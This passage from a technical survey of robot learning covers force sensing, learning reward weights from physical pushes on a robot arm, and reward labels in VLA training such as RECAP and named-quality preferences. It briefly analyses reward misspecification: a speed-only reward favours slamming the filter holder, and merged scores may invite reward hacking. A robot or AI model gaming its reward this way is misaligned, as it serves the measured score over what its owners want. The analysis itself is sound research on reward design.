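Zucchini did worst, although it looks most like cucumber, the vegetable the robot had trained on. Lin and colleagues suspect that its firmer skin and softer flesh change the forces on the knife. If they are right, zucchini looked like cucumber on camera but produced forces that the policy had not encountered in its 50 training strokes on cucumber.

### Putting force into the recording

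The peeling robot needed a force sensor, a SpaceMouse and a very patient operator. Collecting thousands of hours of demonstrations this way would be very expensive, so several groups have built tools that let people record demonstrations without a robot.

*FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a handheld gripper that works like a pair of scissors. Rigid links connect the handles to the gripper's tips, so a person squeezing an object feels roughly half to two-thirds of the force at the tips. Many earlier handheld grippers use a trigger and a series of moving parts, so the person feels much less of that force. Three people with no experience of operating robots used FOMI and a common trigger-driven gripper to pick up potato chips, insert a tube, wash a dish and open a zipped pouch. They completed 87% of their attempts with FOMI and 65% with the trigger-driven gripper. In the chip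 task, where breaking a chip counted as a failure, they failed 12% of attempts with FOMI and 32% with the other gripper.

FOMI passes the force to the person's hand but does not record it. The data consist of camera images, the tool's position and how far the gripper is open. If a person feels a chip start to give and stops squeezing, the recording shows the width at which the gripper stopped, but not why it stopped. Even without force input, a VLA trained on 100 demonstrations per task succeeded 78% of the time on average.

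FOMI can also steer a robot from a distance, though the operator then feels nothing of the object. In the same experiments, 25 demonstrations recorded this way produced a success rate of 70.5%, compared with 42% for 25 recorded by hand. Shen and colleagues think this may be because the steered robot records exactly what it will later see and do. Matching the robot may matter more than letting the person feel the object, at least when there are few recordings. *Tacinf* (2026) describes a handheld tool that tries to provide more of both, with a motor that pushes back on the user's fingers and sensors that record the contact.

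Gloves can record force on a much larger scale. *FACT* (Cao, Hong et al., 2026) presents EgoForce, about 2,000 hours of recordings of 1,000 people performing 1,000 tasks while wearing touch-sensitive gloves and cameras on the head and wrists. To make readings from different gloves comparable, the researchers pressed an inflatable bladder against the sensors at known pressures. They trained a robot model, also called FACT, on these recordings and 100 hours of robot data. The model predicts the coming force on each fingertip together with the movement, so that the two predictions can influence each other.

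Cao and colleagues tested whether the force readings mattered by training the same model on the human recordings without them. Success at opening a test tube fell from 80% to 0%. On a task that involved turning the volume dial of a pipette, a lab tool for measuring out liquid, the robot gripped the dial in two of ten attempts instead of five, and its average error rose from 6.4 to 20.5 microlitres. Success at grasping several objects at once stayed at 40%. With ten attempts per task, the percentages are rough, but a drop from eight successes to none is unlikely to be luck. The difference between tasks makes sense, because holding a second object depends largely on where the fingers go, while opening a tight cap depends on how hard they press and twist.

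A glove records the force that a person used, which may differ from the force they intended, as the finger-pressing experiments showed. Also, nobody graded the EgoForce recordings the way the peeling expert graded the strokes, so a model trained on those recordings learns the force people typically use, including people who use too much.

Some recordings contain no preference at all. In *ACTS* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), five team members used handheld touch sensors to push, slide and pivot a rope, a block and a computer motherboard for a total of 4.9 hours. Each sensor is a soft gel pad with a camera behind it, and software estimates the force from the way the gel deforms. The operators had no task to complete and were exploring what happens on contact. The resulting model predicts what the cameras and touch sensors will register next. Such a model might one day help a robot foresee that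 a harder push will make the block slip, but it has no information about whether anyone wants that.

The force estimates in ACTS also cover only the force straight into the gel, not the sideways force that governs sliding. Their error was about 0.3 newtons on a calibration machine, and Ma and colleagues could not measure it while people were handling the objects. An error of that size hardly matters when scrubbing a pan but could matter a great deal when holding a raspberry.

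### Whether a robot needs to sense force

Xie and Correll take seriously the possibility that cameras are enough and all this equipment is unnecessary. They concluded that, apart from a few tasks such as pouring, inserting pegs and handling delicate objects, imitation learning had not reached the speed and dynamism at which force really matters. They also noted that a robot can often deal with force indirectly, through a springy controller or soft fingers. Similarly, people with numbed fingertips become very clumsy but can eventually finish a task by watching their hands.

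In *Learning Physical Interaction*, Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead argue that touch provides "essential feedback". Once a robot touches an object, they say, its hand may hide the object from the cameras, and the most important information becomes where the contact is, whether it is stable and how large the force has grown. Their main review covers 53 papers, but they selected only methods that use or predict force or touch. Xie and Correll's selection was similar, so neither collection can show how often a robot does well without touch.

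The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. Xie and Correll also found that adding force consistently made robots faster and more robust, and they expect future foundation models to need it. The newer experiments mostly suggest that the need for force input depends on the task. FOMI's dish washing and chip handling went well without it, whereas FACT's test tube handling did not. DexForce found that force readings never made a policy worse and helped most in work requiring precision. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a more recent review, reports that imitation learning has so far relied mainly on vision.

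Almost all of this evidence concerns whether the robot finished the task, but a robot can finish a task in a way its owner would dislike. In an unusually clear example, *GIFT* (2026) recorded people wearing a force-sensing glove and trained two policies for a robot hand on the same demonstrations, one with fingertip force among its inputs and one without. Both succeeded in all 25 attempts, but the policy with force information held the object with a typical grip of 1.20 newtons, while the other used 2.55 newtons.

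The two policies have the same success rate, so someone judging by that alone would not pay for force sensing. The difference between the policies would become obvious with a ripe peach or a person's wrist. Xie and Correll describe a similar result for a robot arm trained in simulation, where policies without force input took longer, succeeded less often and pressed harder. Comparisons like these are still rare because most researchers do not report how much force their robots use. Only seven of the 25 works in Xie and Correll's survey did.

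## Pushing a robot arm: what a physical correction tells it

A robot's owner may not know that she minds it gripping a peach too hard or carrying coffee too high until she sees it happen, but she can then reach out and push the arm. Pushing is easier than giving a demonstration because she only has to notice a fault and know which way is better, whereas the Mercedes employees had to try to drive the way they wanted to be driven. People often correct robots by taking over with a remote control, but a push is simpler when the arm is within reach.

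Most arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. They use a springy controller like the one in the table-wiping example, so they give way when pushed and return to the planned path when released. Anyone who wants the cup carried lower has to hold it down the whole way. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued that people usually push for a reason, and that the robot should use the push to revise its objective and do the rest of the task differently.

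### From a push to new weights

Their robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features:

R(path) = θ · Φ(path)

Φ lists the path's features, such as how low the cup is, how upright it is and how far it is from the person, each summed along the path. θ lists the weights on those features. The robot knows the features but not the weights the person would choose, so it plans the path that scores best under its current guess of the weights.

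When someone pushes, the robot first estimates which path she wants. Moving only the point where she pushed would make the arm jump there and back, so the robot bends the path smoothly around that point and leaves the start and end where they were. A harder push makes a larger bend. It then compares the two paths and updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

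If a feature's value is higher on the corrected path, its weight rises in proportion to the difference, and α sets the size of the step. The robot then replans the whole path with the new weights, so an early push can change the rest of the trip. In a simulation with a laptop in the way, a robot that learned this way needed fewer pushes than one that only bent its path without updating the weights. The learning also carries over to other objects, so if someone pushes the cup lower over one table, the robot carries it lower over the next.

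The rule comes from a version of Jeon and colleagues' formula, with β fixed at 1 and an added cost for the effort of pushing. After one push, the robot looks for the θ that maximises

θ · (difference in features) − |θ − old θ|² / (2α)

The first term favours weights that score the corrected path much better than the original. The second keeps the weights close to the previous estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, so α also determines how readily the robot moves away from that estimate.

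A fuller calculation would track the probability of every possible set of weights, but that takes too long while someone is holding the arm. In a simulation simple enough to run both methods, the shortcut lost 0.62 in reward relative to the ideal path on a normalised scale, slightly more than the fuller calculation's 0.55.

Losey and colleagues tested the idea by having ten participants correct a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Each person did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that yielded to pushes but didn't learn from them. With the learning arm, participants used less total force and pushed for less time, and the arm's path came closer to the intended one. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning arm 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.70 for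 the yielding arm, and 4.80 against 1.80 for working with them. They found the learning arm no more predictable, at 4.70 against 4.90. One participant said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

The yielding arm could not learn at all, so it is unsurprising that people noticed the difference. A more serious limit is that the researchers chose the preference and showed participants the path to aim for. This made the results comparable, but the study tested only whether people could convey a preference that someone else had already made explicit, not whether they could convey one they could not have described.

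### Pushes that change too much

A person who pushes a robot arm rarely changes only one feature of its motion. Suppose the robot measures how low a cup is and how close it is to the person, both in centimetres and averaged over the path, and gives each measurement a weight that starts at zero. The person pushes the cup down by 10 cm and accidentally pulls it 4 cm nearer to herself. With a step of 0.05 per centimetre, the weight on lowness rises by 0.5 and the weight on closeness by 0.2.

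The robot now scores being close to her more highly, a preference she never had. Because it replans to get the highest total score, it will move nearer to her wherever that barely lowers its score on the other features, including on parts of the path she never touched. She has to push it away again, and that push may have side effects too.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, lowness changed by 10 and closeness by 4, so the weight on lowness moves by 0.5 and the weight on closeness stays the same. The rule requires comparable units, and a tilt of 15 degrees is not obviously a bigger change than a drop of 10 cm, so the researchers scaled their features to make them equally sensitive. The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If she lowers the cup by only 3 cm while accidentally pulling it 4 cm closer, the robot updates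 only the weight on closeness.

In simulation, both rules gave the same result when the person pushed perfectly. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. That pull is a consistent error, like those in the finger-pressing experiments, so it is encouraging that a rule as simple as updating one weight reduces its effect.

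Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but the arm learned the height less well. This may be because some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and so taught the robot nothing about height.

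In both tasks the one-feature rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and people felt they had less to undo. But they pushed about as hard and for about as long with either rule, and felt about equally successful. The advantage is modest, and it was measured in tasks with three features that are easy to see.

### When the preference is not on the list

Both rules assume that the features include whatever the person cares about. Suppose the robot squeezes a paper cup too hard, and its only features are lowness and closeness. When the person tugs at the gripper to loosen it, she also pulls the arm 3 cm towards her. The robot raises the weight on closeness by 0.15 but squeezes as hard as before. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because closeness changed most.

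Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot check whether a push makes sense before learning from it. Their method estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, from each push. If a push looks like a very clumsy way of changing anything on the list, she was probably trying to change something else. The estimate is

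β = k / (2λ · (|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here u is her push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. Suppose she pushes straight down with 10 newtons to lower the cup, and 9 would have been enough. The difference of squares is 100 − 81 = 19. If she instead uses 10 newtons to twist the cup upright, and this also lowers it as much as 2 newtons could have, the difference is 100 − 4 = 96, and her β is about five times lower than in the first case.

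To decide how low is too low, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes a given list could explain. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability p that a new push is about something on its list, and it multiplies the usual change in weights by p. When p is 0.1, a change of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05.

In a further study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list left out the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the arm that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable. When the list was complete, the two did equally well. People also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not think the arm understood them better or completed the task better. This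 is consistent with the method's design, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the right one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot's known features cannot account for a push, it could stop and ask, and the person might then describe the missing feature in words.

The check fails when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Bobu and colleagues also tested the method on full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop. Some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from those the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Longer feature lists make this mistake more likely, because one of many features can fit almost any single push. Only varied feedback, given in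 situations where the two features are not correlated, would expose it.

A low β is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that a feature is missing or that the formula is a poor model of how this person pushes. Someone with a weak arm or an awkward reach might push inefficiently even when correcting for a feature already in the robot's model.

### Learning without a list

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, dropped the list. Their reward model is a small neural network that scores the robot's situation directly, and it learns from three kinds of feedback by turning each into comparisons. A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself. A corrected stretch of path should score higher than both the stretch it replaced and distorted copies of the correction.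 If the person ranks two of the robot's attempts, the preferred one should score higher. Jeon and colleagues' formula, with β set to 1, converts the scores of two paths into the probability that one is better, and training adjusts the network until it gives all these comparisons high probabilities. The robot trains three such networks and can ask the person to rank a pair of paths on which the networks disagree. It then computes the path with the highest score instead of finding it by trial and error, which would be slow and possibly dangerous with someone standing beside the arm.

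The three kinds of feedback complement each other. A demonstration outlines the whole task, a correction refines one part of it, and a ranking can show that one attempt was worse than another even if the person could not have fixed it. In simulations with six pieces of feedback, two of each kind worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm, five on each of three tasks. With six pieces of feedback, the combined method learned paths closer to the intended ones than all three rival methods did when the task was keeping away from the person. It did better than two of the three when the task was carrying a cup low over a table or scooping and pouring. Participants thought it learned better than any rival. They said they would rather use it than two of the rivals, but those two took over 15 minutes instead of about 10, which may have affected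 their preference.

In tests with simulated people, Mehta and Losey also compared their method with robots that were given a list of features. When the list was complete, their method did as well or worse, because it had to learn the features that the other robots were given. When a feature was missing from the list, their method usually did better. When designers know what people will care about, they should therefore list those features, but they won't have that information for preferences nobody can state.

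The network can't learn preferences about grip pressure either, because its inputs in these experiments were positions, such as those of the arm and of objects. It can't distinguish two grips with the same positions but different pressures, however often someone corrects them. It also treats every detail of a person's input as better than the alternatives, so a habitual error in their demonstrations becomes part of the reward.

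### Several pushes, or a moved laptop

Sometimes a push makes sense only together with the next one. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong spot on a table. Because a person can push only one arm at a time, moving the first towards the right spot squeezes or stretches the bag, and moving the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will conclude that the person doesn't mind if the groceries get squashed.

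Their method scores the whole series of pushes under each candidate set of weights. It adds up the reward of the path after each push, counting earlier paths less, and subtracts the effort of pushing. It compares this total with the best total anyone could have achieved with the same number of pushes under those weights. Finding the best series of pushes is slow, so the robot does it beforehand.

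Nine people corrected the bag-carrying arms five times each, and the robot had to pick the right preference from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the corrections as a series and 53% when it considered only the final path. When it treated each push separately, it was right 31% of the time, no better than guessing. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the series, presumably because people could fix everything. Choosing among three known candidates is much easier than discovering an unknown preference, but the experiment shows that a robot can do much worse if it assumes pushes are independent.

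Pushing the arm can also leave it unclear which object a person has in mind. If a cup stands next to a laptop, steering the arm away from one steers it away from both. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose moving the objects instead. The robot replays the same motion in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the arm's speed and posture cannot explain why the motion became acceptable, because they never changed.

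Ngui and colleagues trained several models on such edits and on ordinary arm movements. With a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could learn from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. When trained on the edits, a model that used each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two models that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area. These two did better on a conditional preference, avoiding the laptop only when carrying an open cup, but all the models learned from arm movements in that test.

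The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not run a user study yet, so we don't know whether other people would find it natural to move the laptop when the robot made the mistake. Edits also cannot replace pushes for preferences about the robot's own motion, such as its speed. Losey and colleagues noted earlier that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended path from a push.

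### Pressing harder or moving lower

All of these methods interpret a correction as a change in the position of the arm or an object. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lets people correct force as well. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, improves a policy with extra human data from situations where it goes wrong. Here, the policy keeps running while the person pushes a handle near the end of the arm, so she can feel the motion the policy commands and add to it. A button on the handle records when she starts and stops, and a sensor measures the contact force.

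A residual policy like the peeling robot's then learns from these recordings. Fifty times a second, it sends a springy controller a target force and a change to the planned position. As with the hand-guided peeling strokes, recorded positions alone would not be enough, because they leave out the part of the pressure that came from the person.

The researchers tested this on two tasks: standing books up on a shelf and fitting a thin belt around two pulleys. With 50 correction episodes per task, success rose from 40% to 100% on the books and from 20% to 70% on the belt, in 20 attempts each. The best version without force scored 45 percentage points lower on the books and 20 lower on the belt. The gap on the books is very unlikely to be luck, but the gap on the belt is only four attempts and could be. On the books, one version without force reached the last stage in 70% of its attempts but completed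 the task in only 35%. In that stage, the robot has to press the books firmly against the shelf wall.

Pushing also worked better than taking over completely, which scored 45 points lower on the books and 30 lower on the belt. When a person takes over an arm that is pressing on something, she cannot instantly reproduce its force, and the resulting jerk goes into the training data. The method is somewhat sensitive to the residual policy's inputs. Xu and colleagues tried the policy with and without the original policy's action as an input, and reported the better version for each task. The worse version scored 75% on the books and 25% on the belt.

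These measurements can show whether a push changed the arm's position, the contact force, or both. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, about what Xu and colleagues used, and someone presses down on it with 5 newtons. In free air, the arm sinks by 5 millimetres and the contact force stays at zero. On a hard table, the arm stays still and the contact force rises by 5 newtons. On a sponge, the arm sinks and the contact force rises.

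It is harder to tell what the person meant. The wiping robot, for example, aims 5 millimetres below the tabletop and so presses with 5 newtons. If its owner pushes down until it presses with 10, a robot using Losey and colleagues' rule would treat the push as a wish for a lower path. If it ended up aiming 10 millimetres below the surface, it would press with the right force on that table, but with 15 newtons on a table 5 millimetres higher and only 5 on one 5 millimetres lower. Bobu and colleagues' check would probably not flag the push, since pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower an arm.

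A target force of 10 newtons would carry over to all three tables, but it would be wrong if she really wanted the cloth to reach the bottom of a groove. Xu and colleagues did not have to settle such questions, because they measured whether the books stood and the belt went on, not whether the robot pressed as hard as the person wanted. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), a more recent alternative, describes a robot that learns both its motion and how readily to yield from a few demonstrations, then improves by reinforcement learning instead of human corrections. People then don't have to push the robot, but someone has to build the right amount of force into the reward.

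A robot could separate the two wishes by collecting corrections on surfaces of different heights. If the owner always stops pushing at about the same force, she probably cares about force, and if she always stops at the same height, she probably cares about position. Even then, the force she settles on may not be quite the one she wants, because people in the finger experiments judged their own presses badly. With a robot, though, she can look at the table afterwards and push again.

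## Espresso, laundry and table setting: what a reward for success and speed leaves out

For a coffee robot to keep improving without someone beside it all day pushing its arm, it has to learn from its own attempts, and those attempts have to be scored. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence did this with a VLA of the same name, pronounced "pi-star 0.6". The training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and takeovers in which an expert steers the robot remotely when it goes wrong.

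The robot has two arms with two-finger grippers. Amin and colleagues trained it to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes in a factory. To make the espresso, it grinds the beans, tamps the ground coffee (presses it flat and firm), locks the filter holder into the machine, fetches a cup, brews the coffee and serves it.

### From one label to thousands of marked actions

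After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. That label fixes the reward at every time step:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The robot acts 50 times a second, so its total reward is about −6,000 for a successful espresso that takes 120 seconds and about −5,000 for one that takes 100 seconds.

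A total for the whole attempt doesn't show which of those thousands of actions helped. Amin and colleagues therefore train a value function, a second network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how much reward is still to come. When an attempt is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. If the robot fumbles a sleeve, the predicted number of steps left goes up.

The advantage of an action measures how much better things then went than the value function predicted:

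advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 930. The advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped the filter holder and the prediction had risen to 1,400 steps, the advantage would have been −50 − 1,400 + 1,000 = −450.

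Each action then gets the label "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, a robot trained on good demonstrations succeeded often but worked slowly, so they raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive.

The policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the mark included in its text input, so it learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot runs, the input always contains the positive mark. The robot makes more attempts, people label them, and the process repeats. Each round starts from the general pretrained model, which helps keep the policy from drifting.

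The peeling robot's tuning also favoured the better parts of its data, but by giving poor moments less weight. When Amin and colleagues tried a weighting method on their laundry data, the robot succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. They can also strengthen the effect of the positive mark while the robot is working, though they warn that strong settings can cause "overly aggressive motions". The reward penalises such motions only if they delay the robot or make it fail.

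### What the reward counts

The researchers mainly measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. On espresso and the hardest laundry task, adding the robot's attempts and the takeovers more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The final robot succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except that laundry task, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

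With T-shirts and shorts, the robot improved without any takeovers. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, its throughput was 50% higher. Its success rate passed 90% in the first round, so most of the later gain was in speed. Box assembly needed more data, and throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

These are impressive results for such long tasks, but speed is the only part of how the robot does a task that the reward measures by degrees. Suppose the robot slams the filter holder into the machine and finishes in 90 seconds, then on another attempt eases it in and finishes in 100. If both count as successes, the slammed attempt earns about 500 more reward. Training will therefore favour slamming, although the machine's owner would probably prefer the gentler attempt.

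The label can reflect some qualities besides completion and speed. An espresso counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. Raters judge several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combine these judgements into a single label of success or failure. A rater who dislikes the slamming can therefore treat it as a failure or let it pass, but can't have the attempt labelled slightly worse.

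The robot also cannot detect some qualities. It has three cameras and measures the positions of its joints and grippers, but has no force sensor. Tamping depends mostly on force, and it affects how water runs through the coffee. As with the table-wiping robot, the force depends on where the arm aims and how stiff it is. The value function takes only camera images as input, so it cannot distinguish a firm tamp from a light one unless the difference is visible in them.

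This specification gap may do little harm, because the policy began by imitating people who presumably tamped sensibly, and a very bad tamp might cause a visible mess. But Amin and colleagues do not report tamping force or taste, so the results do not show whether the coffee got better or worse as the robot got faster.

Labels can work very well when people can see what they want. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The shirt always started in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, reinforcement learning alone produced this result, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections in the data for this test, so takeovers may have helped.

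The robot took more than a thousand attempts to learn the collar rule, which a person could have explained in one sentence. But the rater only had to look at the finished shirt to choose a label. For a preference about tamping, someone would have had to measure the force or taste the coffee first.

### Treating every takeover as right

During a takeover, RECAP ignores the value function and marks every human action as positive. Amin and colleagues found this useful, and consider it reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. The value function might also score some good corrections too low. For example, an operator who unfolds a botched shirt to start again is doing the right thing, but may seem to be losing time over the next second.

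They do not claim that the assumption holds. They say that taking over from the robot is disruptive, and that even experts cannot intervene with consistent quality or improve "subtle aspects of the behavior, such as overall speed". In their view, takeovers are for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not have found, while the robot's own attempts refine the details. Correcting the laundry robot became hard once it was nearly as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task.

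This division of labour works for speed because the reward measures speed. The reward doesn't measure a subtle quality such as gentleness, and takeovers are too crude to teach it. The robot will be about as gentle as its demonstrators were, or less gentle if roughness saves time.

RECAP marks every takeover as positive, which can also teach the robot the operator's faults. Xu and colleagues' operators caused a jerk when they took over an arm that was pressing on something, and RECAP would mark that kind of jerk as good. If an operator always grips too hard, RECAP would mark that grip as good too.

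*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the robotics team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a way to learn more from each takeover. When the robot is about to fail, the operator pauses it and picks an earlier moment. The robot retraces its movements to that point, and the operator continues from there. This pairs each correction with the robot behaviour it replaced, and the policy learns to act more like the correction and less like the original behaviour.

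The Meituan team tested this method by having a robot plug in an Ethernet cable, using 200 demonstrations and 450 episodes with corrections. The robot succeeded in 70% of 30 attempts, a higher rate than a robot trained with RECAP on the same data. The pairs show what the operator changed, much like Mehta and Losey's comparisons between a corrected path and the original. But the method still treats everything the operator did as better, and the policy's only inputs are still images, the instruction and the robot's own position.

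### Which is better, and at what?

Instead of labelling one attempt, a person can compare two. Researchers have long trained reward models by showing people pairs of attempts and asking which is better overall. The Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of attempts A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1.

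In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall question is often too ambiguous to answer. They give the example of a robot at Stanford putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast.

If half the annotators prefer the first attempt and half the second, the model fits their answers best by giving both attempts the same score. Neither hygiene nor dropped toast then affects the scores, although every annotator cared about at least one of them. Asking more people the same question will only add support for equal scores.

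Torne and colleagues let annotators name the qualities they care about, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and say which attempt is better on each. The reward model gives an attempt a separate score for each named quality. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(better attempt | quality) − r(worse attempt | quality))

and adds up the losses over all the qualities and pairs. If the model scores the better attempt two units higher on hygiene, the loss is 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. When an annotator judges two attempts equal on some quality, the method discards that answer.

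A single pretrained vision-language model produces all the scores. It receives the attempt's images and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" Because the quality is part of the question's text, what the model learns about "speed" can carry over when an annotator writes "fast" instead.

The policy is a VLA that imitates all the recorded attempts, each with its scores written into the prompt. For one toast attempt, the prompt lists 0.5 for speed, −0.8 for smoothness, −1.5 for destroying the toast, −2.1 for hygiene and −0.2 for plating, all in standard deviations from the average. Training maximises

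log P(action | observation, quality 1, score 1, …, quality K, score K)

summed over all the steps. RECAP uses one positive or negative mark in a similar way. Here, someone who wants clean, smooth service can ask for high scores on hygiene and smoothness, whatever the scores of any particular recording.

The method sometimes produces combinations that nobody recorded. In a simulation, the demonstrations included fast and slow ways of putting a nut on the left peg but only slow ways of putting it on the right. When Torne and colleagues asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the robot took an average of 253 steps. A robot trained on overall preferences needed more than 390.

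### Results on four real tasks

The researchers compared their method with several others on a real arm, with about 20 attempts per method on each task. The table shows the success rates. The method in the second row adds the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations, so it uses success labels but no comparisons.

| Training | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a bowl | Average |
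|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, many more video pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average for named qualities is 38 percentage points above the next best. The toast results also support the argument about ambiguity. The robot trained on 295 overall comparisons never succeeded, and the one trained on 1,492 succeeded twice in 20 attempts. The robot trained on named qualities learned from 295 pairs of videos, with several answers about each, and succeeded 14 times.

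The cube task somewhat inflates the average for named qualities. The robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers chose, and they treated each bowl as a named quality. The other methods had no separate score for each bowl, and with them the cube ended up in nearly random places. Choosing the right bowl is useful, but it concerns which task to do rather than how to do it. Without the cube task, named qualities average 73%, against 40% for the next best method. The advantage in folding shorts is also uncertain, because it rests on 11 successes against six.

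In table setting, the most relevant task here, robots trained on success alone learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. A dropped plate can still count as a success if it lands in the right place, just as a slammed filter holder can.

It is less clear that naming carefulness fixed this. Torne and colleagues list careful motion among the qualities for this task, but their example prompt covers only where four kinds of item go and how formal the setting is. That makes five qualities, the same number their data summary lists for the task. The robot may have become gentler because annotators counted a dropped plate as badly placed. The researchers don't report how many plates any method dropped.

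They did not test RECAP on the real arm. In simulation, they tested a method based on it, which succeeded 17% of the time at putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. A robot trained on named qualities succeeded 84% of the time. One trained on overall preferences reached 79% with the same number of answers to learn from, and with only three training runs of each method, that five-point difference could easily be chance. On this task, most of the gain over the RECAP-based method seems to have come from comparing attempts instead of labelling them, and little from naming qualities.

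In the same simulation, a robot trained with the average of the named-quality scores succeeded only 18% of the time. Torne and colleagues say that merging scores discards useful information and makes reward hacking more likely. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because this robot also used a weighting method, and weighting did poorly in Amin and colleagues' laundry test as well.

### What annotators can see and name

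For the toast task, annotators wrote their own labels for the qualities they judged, and the 295 comparisons produced 41 different labels. Many were synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics. Plating quality, cleanliness and speed each came up more than 280 times, so annotators judged nearly every pair on those three qualities.

A person can see all of these things. The annotators watched two videos side by side and never touched the toast, the plate or the robot. *PSR* (2026), which describes a robot model that predicts how physical contact will unfold, points out that states can look alike but involve different contact forces.

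One of the two robot grips in *GIFT* is about twice as strong as the other, but an annotator asked which was gentler might well see no difference and call them equal. The method would then discard her answer. If she guessed instead, she would add noise. Even if she knew the right answer, the reward model would still have to find the difference in small images of 128 by 128 pixels. For setting the table, the model receives only one time step in every 20, so it could miss a short drop that the annotator noticed.

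Some forces leave visible traces, such as a crushed slice of toast, and annotators used damage to the toast as a quality. A preference about what people feel is harder to judge by sight, since a hand on someone's wrist may look the same whether or not it hurts.

Several VLAs already take force or touch as input. *A2I-VLA* (2026) lists ForceVLA, which reads forces and twisting forces along with camera images, and Tactile-VLA, which uses touch to help control both position and force. A reward model given such readings could learn to score a grip. But annotators would still have to hold the object afterwards, or be the person the robot was holding, to know which grip was better.

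Annotators must also be able to name what they care about. Reed and colleagues' ball catchers relied on their angle of gaze without knowing it, and an annotator could likewise dislike the way a robot hands over a plate without being able to say why. An overall preference can capture that dislike because the annotator only has to pick the other video, whereas a list of named qualities captures it only if one of them fits. An annotator could add "overall" as one more quality, which would keep some of the advantages of both.

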